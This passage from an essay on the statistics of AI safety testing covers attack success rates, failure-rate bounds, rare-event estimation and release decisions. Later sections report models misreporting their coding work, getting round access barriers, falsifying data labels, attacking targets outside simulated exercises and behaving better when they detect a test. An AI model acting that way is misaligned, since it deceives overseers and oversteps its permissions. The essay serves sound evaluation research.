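A developer who wants to know where a model is weak also has to spread its tests, since a thousand examples of one fault may need only one repair. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, grouped 1,253 hard tasks in mathematics, code and other subjects by which of 18 models failed them. The test was to rank these groups by how badly a new model did on each. With 50 tasks spread over the groups, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks. With 500 tasks the two methods were almost equal, at 0.82 and 0.80, and choosing the tasks with the most uncertain outcomes recovered the ranking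 perfectly. The best way to search therefore depends on the budget. (These were failures of ability, and harmful behavior may not group as neatly.)

### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers often summarize red-teaming results by the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which an attack got an answer that a judge marked as harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates are unsound. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity. That quantity depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the testers draw from, and what the attacker is allowed to do.

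The number of attempts can matter more than anything else. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89 percent of goals and another on 31 percent. The first method had 392 answers per goal to choose from, and the second had one. If each attempt had only a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts would be

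$$1-(1-0.01)^{392} = 0.98$$

They also sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 unmodified prompts, and for 83 percent of the prompts at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 specialized methods reached 88 percent on the same model. Much of the apparent strength of such methods may therefore come from repeated tries. A developer worried about a determined attacker, who can keep trying, may well want the figure for many attempts, but that figure doesn't estimate how often a single answer to an ordinary user causes harm.

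Test prompts can also be less harmful than their labels suggest. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of ten prompts that supposedly violated OpenAI's rules on political activity and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that the rules clearly allowed. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

Judges make mistakes as well. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

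$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on them, so the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent.

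False alarms distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 percent, and a judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. The measured rate is then 1.09 percent, about eleven times the true rate. In 10,000 tests, the judge would flag about 109 answers, of which only 9 would be harmful. People can easily correct this error by checking the flagged answers, but they would not see the one harmful answer that the judge missed. Some judges are too inaccurate to be useful. In one group of tests on agents that run code, Saban found that success rates according to an AI judge differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from those measured by what the code did.

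Much red-teaming is meant to find failures rather than estimate their rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it can serve as an existence proof, showing that a failure is possible and sometimes revealing a kind that nobody had thought of. One confirmed example is enough for that, however the team found it.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose a developer runs $n$ independent tests, drawn at random from some distribution of prompts, and sees no failures. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate $p$ is the rate at which a clean run would still happen 5 percent of the time:

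$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. A bound this low matters because people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day.

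Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean run should change someone's beliefs. Let $p_u$ be an unacceptable failure rate and $rp_u$ an acceptable one, with $r$ less than 1. A clean run multiplies the odds that the rate is unacceptable by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^n$$

To cut these odds to a fraction $\tau$ of what they were, the developer needs

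$$n \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

Take a test set of 520 prompts and even starting odds. If the two possible rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean run lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 7 percent. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same clean run lowers it only to 44 percent. Kaur gives the number of clean tests needed for several standards, where the last three columns compare each rate with half that rate:

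| Failure rate to rule out | 95% upper bound | Odds halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The losses determine which column applies. A developer who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the last column. If no one can run more than 100,000 tests, a run without failures can't halve the odds for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

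Kaur also compared eight public test suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts, against these requirements. Seven were large enough to give a 95 percent bound of 1 percent, and none was large enough for 0.1 percent. On AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would show no failures 59 percent of the time. To compare two models, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. With the eight suites, the chance ranged from 15 to 59 percent. The audit used only the number of prompts and assumed failure rates, so it does not assess the quality of the suites, one of which tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

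A single failure can be evidence that a model's failure rate is low. On 520 prompts, a model with a 1 percent failure rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5 percent rate should fail two or three times. Exactly one failure therefore favors the lower rate and cuts the odds of the higher one by a factor of about seven. But if the developer wants to know whether the model can produce a particular output at all, one reproduced failure shows that it can, while no feasible number of clean tests could rule it out.

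### When more tests of the same kind don't help

The formulas assume independent tests, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With $m$ prompts per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the usual correction divides the number of tests by $1+(m-1)\rho$. If 300 prompts come from 12 templates with 25 prompts each, and the correlation is 0.1, they are equivalent to roughly 88 independent tests. A run with no failures then bounds the failure rate at about 3.4 percent instead of 1 percent. Adding more prompts from the same templates would lower this bound only slowly.

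Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to an answer more harmful than a fixed reference. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of harmful answers. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that lead to a harmful answer but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is what users would experience.

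Running more tests also can't correct for prompts that differ from those in real use. A run with no failures limits the failure rate only for prompts like the ones tested. It places no limit on the rate in real use without an assumption that connects the two. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is to be expected, since most users aren't trying to cause harm. The test prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to check this against.

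A developer can learn more from a better test than from a larger one. Suppose a skilled red team would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the team can't break the model, the odds that it is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 percent, a developer would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. But if the team would instead break an acceptable model 85 percent of the time, an unsuccessful attempt lowers the odds by only a third. The size of the drop depends on how much the team's success rates on unsafe and acceptable models differ, and an attack success rate gives at most one of them.

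These percentages are Kaur's illustrations. To measure the first one, a developer would have to test the red team on a model known to be unsafe, which few developers report doing. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, even if the team sends hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test can show how close a model came to failing even when the model passes. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a single answer to it shows the behavior being tested. Angell and colleagues had each of five models answer 313 harmful queries 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the queries, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74 percent. Most of these queries had a low but nonzero elicitation probability, which an ordinary test would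 have recorded as zero.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the largest of these probabilities to predict what will happen with many more queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, which is the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) \approx A + B\log n$$

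The method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each of, say, 1,000 test queries.
2. Take the ten highest and fit a straight line to them on the scale above.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

On this scale, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2 percent, for the worst in 10,000 and $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7 percent, for the worst in 100,000. The developer can therefore anticipate a problem even though no test has produced a harmful answer.

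Jones and colleagues tested this method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the ten with the highest probabilities. Because 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off to produce that average. The method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time and the alternative 72 percent of the time, which matters because underestimates give false reassurance.

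In most of these tests, the "behavior" was one fixed sentence, because calculating a model's probability of writing a given sentence takes little compute. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test in which they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75 percent of the time the forecast was right about whether at least one query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

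The forecasting method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. Attackers who adapt to the model violate this assumption. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, which covers far fewer queries than a widely used model receives. A developer could reduce both problems by continuing to forecast from real queries after release, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

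The distribution is especially important because small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each harmful query, without trying to make them more effective. For one query, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst paraphrase. A low elicitation probability for a single query therefore gives little reassurance. But with estimates for many queries, the developer can calculate the chance that the highest elicitation probability among $n$ new queries exceeds some level. If one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10 percent, the next 1,000 queries have a 63 percent chance of including at least one such query.

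### Sampling from a model that fails more often

To find the probability of one specified failure, a developer can use importance sampling. The developer samples from an altered model $q$ that fails much more often than the real model $p$, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q$$

Here $y_i$ is a sampled answer, and $\Phi(y_i)$ is 1 if it is a failure and 0 otherwise. The average is correct as long as $q$ can produce every failure that $p$ can. This is the same idea as weighting the three kinds of request by their share of use.

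Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 answers. The altered model fails half the time, and each failure is 5,000 times as likely as in the real model, so it gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. In 1,000 samples the developer would see about 500 failures and estimate the rate as $500 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000 = 0.0001$, with a standard error of about 3 percent of the estimate. Sampling from the real model would take about 10 million answers to reach the same accuracy.

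The method's estimates are right on average, but a single estimate can be far off if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose the real model can fail in two ways, with probabilities of 0.00008 and 0.00002, and the altered model produces the first in 40 percent of its answers but the second only once in 100,000. With 1,000 samples, there is a 99 percent chance that the developer never sees the second kind of failure and gets an estimate about 20 percent too low. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, one such failure appears with a weight of 2, and the estimate is more than 20 times too high.

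Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two sources of error. If $r$ is the altered model's failure rate and $\mu$ is the true rate, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how much the altered model distorts the relative frequency of different failures. The first term falls as failures become more common, but training a model to fail often usually makes it favor a few easy failures, which raises the second. Yang and colleagues therefore train the altered model with a penalty for moving away from the original, and adjust the strength of the penalty according to how uneven the weights are.

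They tested the method on 319 events in two small language models. They mostly chose harmless events, such as a story containing a particular rare word, because they could calculate the true probabilities of these accurately. For 60 events in GPT-2 with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, they used only 128 samples per estimate after training. Typically, 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the truth. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, the method needed less than an 800th as much computing as ordinary sampling, including the computing used to train the altered model. For a more common event, with a probability of 0.26 percent, it needed about 59 times as much computing as ordinary sampling because of the training.

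Nobody has shown that this accuracy carries over to real harms. The training needs a signal that guides the model toward the failure, which is easy to define when the failure is using a particular word but harder when it is deception. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the altered model may miss kinds of failure that never appeared in the samples, even when the weights look well behaved.

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on answers that an AI judge considered harmful. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. For much rarer harms, they had no reliable reference to check their estimates against. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers usually can't use it, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates.

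Another method samples only from the original model but concentrates the sampling where failures are likely. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at several points while it writes a batch of answers. They copy unfinished answers from rare groups that may lead to a failure, drop some from common groups, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. On one rare event, the best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling, a much smaller gain than in Yang and colleagues' tests.

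The advantage is that a developer can reuse the samples if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues broadened a definition of toxic text to include milder cases, two methods whose samples targeted the original definition gave estimates about 60 percent too low. Most versions of their own method gave estimates within about 2 percent.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes forecasting as suited to predicting when rare failures might emerge at scale, and its own method, importance sampling, as a way to measure individual rare events precisely. Importance sampling can also supply the accurate elicitation probabilities that a forecast needs for its highest-risk queries.

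### Many cheap queries or a few costly ones

A red team that uses a language model to write test queries must choose between a cheaper model, which writes more queries for the same money, and a stronger one, which may write better queries. Jones and colleagues tested whether they could use their forecasts to choose between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. The goal was to find the single query with the highest elicitation probability.

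The red team first got 100 to 1,000 queries each from Haiku and Sonnet, then forecast the best query it would find if it spent its whole budget on one model or the other. If the budget covered 50,000 Haiku queries and Sonnet's cost ten times as much, for example, it had to compare the best of 50,000 from Haiku with the best of 5,000 from Sonnet. In one case, Sonnet's queries were better and improved faster as their number grew, but the red team correctly forecast that Haiku would do better because the budget bought ten times as many of its queries.

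Over 223 combinations of budget, price and sample size, the forecast picked the better model 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the model that was better more often. The improvement is small, but many of the wrong choices were between models that would have done almost equally well. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues didn't report the average regret, which would show more directly how useful the forecasts were.

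The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Since the cheap model writes more queries for the same budget, its forecast always extrapolates further, so this error probably favors the cheap model. A red team could guard against it by spending the budget in stages and making a new forecast after each stage.

### When to stop testing

For some harms, a single failure is enough to require a repair. The developer should then stop testing the current version once there are enough examples to repair it well. If the failure rate is 1 percent, finding the first failure takes 100 tests on average. Another thousand tests would give a better estimate of the rate, but that estimate would be of little use because this version won't be released.

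After the repair, the developer has to restart the count of clean tests, because the earlier tests were of a different model. The developer also needs new prompts, because the repair may work only for the exact wording that failed. Angell and colleagues' paraphrases show how much a new wording can change the risk.

Repeating this cycle until a run is clean makes a false pass more likely. A model with a 1 percent failure rate has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If the repairs don't lower that rate and the developer tries up to ten times, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 40 percent. A developer who expects several rounds should therefore require a longer clean run than it would for a single attempt, or run a separate final test with no further tries if the model fails.

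For less serious harms, release may depend on the failure rate, in which case a single failure doesn't rule it out. A developer can show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent by running 299 tests with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. But it has to choose one of these plans in advance. If it starts with 299 tests and moves on to the next plan whenever there are too many failures to pass, a model with a true rate of 1 percent will pass about 9 percent of the time instead of 5.

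Kaur's comparison of two rates gives the developer a rule to check after every test. When the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, each failure doubles the odds of the higher rate, and each clean test lowers them by about half a percent. One failure therefore cancels out about 138 clean tests. If the developer releases the model once the odds have fallen to a tenth of their starting value, the model needs 458 tests with no failures or 596 with one. A model whose true rate is 1 percent has at most a 10 percent chance of ever passing, however often the developer checks the results.

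The developer can set an upper limit in the same way, and hold the model back if the odds rise tenfold. A very good or very bad model will reach one of the limits quickly. A model with a true rate between 0.5 and 1 percent may take much longer, so the developer also needs a maximum number of tests. If the losses from releasing and from holding back are about equal at such a rate, more tests would take more effort than they are worth.

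## Safety evaluations that decide whether a model is released

A developer that promises to release a model only if its capability is below some threshold has to show that it is. This is harder than measuring what the model can do. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have had poor tools, too little time or a badly worded task. A test score therefore usually gives a lower limit on a model's ability, but the developer needs an upper limit to show that the model is below the threshold.

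To rule out a capability, the developer needs a test that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computer security. In HonestCyberEval, testers show a model a segment of code containing a planted flaw, which the model has to find and exploit. Real attackers get no such help, so success is only a weak sign of danger. But a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against real software.

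Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model is above the threshold, and can run an easy test of this kind or a hard, realistic one:

| Test | Passes if above the threshold | Passes if below | Chance it is above, after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | 29% | 0.6% |
| Hard | 50% | 1% | 93% | 11% |

The hard test can show that the model is dangerous, but only the easy one can come close to ruling it out.

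### Wald's sequential test

Estimating a failure rate of about 1 percent to within half a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 1,500 prompts. A developer needs far fewer if it only has to tell a good model, which fails 1 percent of the time, from a bad one, which fails 5 percent of the time.

Checking the odds after every test and stopping at an upper or lower limit, as in Kaur's comparison of two rates, is known as the sequential probability ratio test. Abraham Wald worked it out in the 1940s. Here, $k$ harmful and $c$ harmless answers multiply the odds of the higher rate by the ratio

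$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.05}{0.01}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{c}$$

For a 5 percent chance of error each way, the tester accepts the higher rate when this ratio reaches $0.95/0.05 = 19$ and the lower rate when it falls to 1/19. One harmful answer cancels out about 39 harmless ones. The test ends at these points:

| Harmful answers | Accept the 1% rate after | Accept the 5% rate if all of them came within |
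|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 prompts | – |
| 1 | 112 prompts | – |
| 2 | 152 prompts | the first 8 prompts |
| 3 | 192 prompts | the first 48 prompts |

Wald's formula gives an average length of about 107 prompts if the true rate is 1 percent and 64 if it is 5 percent. The exact averages are higher, about 113 and 79, because the last harmful answer usually takes the ratio well past 19. A fixed-length test with error rates of at most 5 percent would need 181 prompts and allow up to four harmful answers.

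The developer saves prompts because it learns very little about the rate itself. After 72 harmless answers and no harmful ones, the 95 percent upper bound is still about 4 percent. Models with rates in between can go either way:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 113 |
| 2% | 74% | 156 |
| 3% | 36% | 145 |
| 5% | 5% | 79 |

If a 3 percent failure rate would be unacceptable, the developer should test 1 percent against 3 percent instead. By Wald's formula, this takes about 290 prompts on average for a good model and 200 for a bad one. The limits of 19 and 1/19 are also a convention. In the release example, a developer that starts out 80 percent sure of the lower rate would be 98.7 percent sure by the time the model passed, but needs to be only two thirds sure to release it. Whether the additional prompts are worth running depends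 on their cost.

### Choosing safeguards before settling the question

Developers sometimes choose safeguards before their tests give a definite answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The tests concerned the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the capability threshold.

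If Anthropic had clearly found that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, it could have released the model under the ordinary standard, as it did with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic also had to rule out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3. It continued to test the model after release and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

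A small example shows why this can be a sensible choice. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

| | Model is below the threshold | Model is above |
|---|---|---|
| Release with basic safeguards | +10 | −90 |
| Release with strong safeguards | +8 | +8 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

With a 20 percent chance that the model is above the threshold, strong safeguards are the best choice, and finding out for certain whether it is would be worth 1.6. If the developer had no strong safeguards, it would hold the model back, and finding out would be worth 8. Having strong safeguards ready therefore makes the capability question less urgent. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing them before any of its models required them.

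The payoffs also determine which test to run. Basic safeguards are better only if the model has less than a 2 percent chance of being above the threshold. The hard test from the earlier table can't lower that chance far enough, so the developer would use strong safeguards whether the model passed or failed, and the test is worth nothing for this decision. The easy test can lower the chance to 0.6 percent and is worth 0.44.

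This example assumes that the strong safeguards cost only 2 and always work. In reality, they can block legitimate requests, as Anthropic acknowledged, and attackers may get around them, so a developer that relies on them has to test them too. Anthropic offered rewards to people who could break its filters, and expected them to find new ways to do it.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a similar decision. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Before it had a firmer result, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every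 use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that by September 3 the company had concluded that the model met the threshold, and released it as GPT-6 Astra with additional safeguards. Much of the work after August 7 would have been necessary whatever the capability tests showed, because the company had already decided to act as if the model had reached the threshold.

### How the frameworks treat uncertainty

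The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a model at the High capability level only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the Critical level, the same condition also applies during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

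Neither "sufficiently minimize" nor "cannot rule out" implies a particular probability. In the safeguards example, a developer needs to be more than 98 percent sure that the model is below the threshold to use basic safeguards. If the loss were 40 instead of 90, the developer would need to be only 96 percent sure. Two committees that agreed about every test result could therefore disagree about whether the tests had ruled the capability out.

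In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes documentation of this kind before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Such a document could state how sure the company needs to be, which a pass mark on a single test does not show.

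Some requirements now come from law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties such as those under the EU AI Act and uses legal thresholds for computing power. The company's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on those thresholds and can go further than the law requires. A developer may therefore have to collect data for two decisions about the same model, one about legal compliance and one about the developer's own limits.

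### Comparing an open model with what attackers already have

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't add safeguards later, and anyone can retrain the model to remove the existing ones. So before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent to solve hacking challenges.

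They then compared the retrained model with other models. It did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its High level in both areas. Compared with open models that anyone could already download, it might have increased biological capabilities slightly but did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to the decision to release.

The study suggests that either a retrained model reaching the High level or a clear lead over the open models already available could have changed the decision. If a developer can show that a model would give attackers almost nothing beyond what they already have, it doesn't need an absolute estimate of how many attacks the model would enable. Any danger the alternatives share cancels out, as in the choice between models A and B.

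But this comparison has two weaknesses. Attackers may have years to find a better way to retrain the model, so the worst case researchers reach before release is only a lower limit on what is possible. The baseline also rises with each release. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5 percent more dangerous than the best one available, each can call the increase small, but together they raise the danger by 63 percent.

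### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to the Wall Street Journal (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The company confirmed that the model ["didn't quite meet the bar"] (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

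Both of Jain's reasons were comparisons with the predecessor, so neither would have applied if the new model had done at least as well in both areas. A better capability result would probably not have helped, because the model was already ahead on capability. OpenAI could also keep offering the earlier model, so cancelling the release meant giving up only the improvement over it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such tests. In one, a model meets a barrier during office work, such as an access error or a content restriction. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. Another test counts a model's false reports about its coding work, on tasks that OpenAI selected to bring out dishonesty. The company warns that the rates on these tasks won't match those in ordinary use, so they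 are poor estimates of how often a model fails there. They can still help in choosing between two models, because if failures are rare on ordinary tasks, a test using those tasks would have to be much longer to reveal a difference.

### When a model detects the test

All of these tests lose value if a model behaves better when it recognizes them. Return to the release example, in which 20 prompts were worth 1.11 to a developer that was 80 percent sure of having a good model. Now suppose that half the time a bad model recognizes the test from the start and fails only 1 percent of the time throughout, like a good one. The developer's belief in "good" after the test changes as follows:

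| Harmful answers in 20 | Without detection | With detection half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 85% |
| 1 | 64% | 71% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% |

A clean run is now less reassuring. A single harmful answer is also weaker evidence against the model, because a bad model is now less likely to give exactly one. After one harmful answer, the developer's belief that the model is good stays above two thirds, so the developer should release the model and withhold it only after two or more. The value of the test falls from 1.11 to about 0.43. A developer that didn't know about the detection and still required a clean run would gain only 0.19.

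If half of bad models recognize the test and behave like good ones, the chance that a bad model passes Wald's test rises from 5 percent to about 51 percent. More prompts can't fully make up for this. Even a test with unlimited prompts would miss that half, so its value can't exceed 2, whereas perfect information is worth 4. If bad models always recognized the test and behaved like good ones, it would be worth nothing.

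Research in 2025 found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, and more recent models mention being tested more often in their written reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. According to the system card, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

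A developer can try to make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to its last step and had each model continue from there with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Signs of test awareness were much rarer than in Apollo's tests, at 9.6 percent for Astra and 2.8 percent for Sol, but more common than in the original conversations, where the rate was 0.76 percent.

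Comparing two models on the same tasks removes errors that affect both equally. Test awareness doesn't cancel out, because it was more common in Astra, the model that looked safer. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags, so awareness is less likely to explain the whole difference. But this check detects awareness only when a model writes it down, and OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning contained less of the information a monitor needs.

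Detecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which it appeared to have internet access. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Its reasoning often mentioned the possibility that the environment might be a simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, these runs are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real systems. The institute hadn't yet established whether this was true, and noted that other models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their limits.

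### A developer that sets its own stakes

The value of a test depends on the losses it could prevent, and so far the developer has chosen the figures for those losses itself. A critic may object that this lets the developer justify almost any decision. In the release example, after one harmful answer in 20, the developer was 64 percent sure that the model was good, which was below the two thirds needed for release. If the developer changes the loss from a bad release from 20 to 15, it needs to be only 60 percent sure, and the same test result permits release.

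Even an honest developer can have too little reason to test when most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a bad release causes a loss of 20, but nine tenths of it falls on others. Counting only its own loss of 2, the developer would release the model unless at least three of the 20 answers were harmful. The test is then worth 0.02 to the developer instead of 1.11. If each prompt costs 0.002, the 20 prompts cost 0.04, which is more than the test is worth to the developer, so it has no reason to run it.

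A developer can also favor one result by choosing when to stop testing, like the developer that moved on to a longer test whenever there were too many failures. A developer that checks an ordinary 95 percent bound after every answer, with no limit on the number of prompts, would eventually pass even a model whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold. The stopping plan doesn't matter to a developer that only wants to update its own beliefs correctly, since 72 harmless answers are the same evidence under any plan. Outsiders need to know the plan because they can't tell without it how often a bad model would have passed.

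One reply is to fix the rules before testing. This makes it harder to change the stakes quietly, but the developer can still revise its own rules. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. A rival's release can be a good reason to reconsider, since it reduces the additional harm that a second release can do, as in the gpt-oss comparison. But the clause lets a developer under commercial pressure decide whether its own limits still apply.

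A second reply is to use a test that remains valid whenever the developer stops. It works like a fair bet. Imagine that a skeptic who thinks the model fails at least 5 percent of the time offers the developer a bet on each answer. The developer starts with 1 euro, and its stake grows by a factor of $0.99/0.95 = 1.042$ after a harmless answer and shrinks to a fifth after a harmful one. If the failure rate is exactly 5 percent, the average result of each bet is

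$$0.95 \times \frac{0.99}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 1$$

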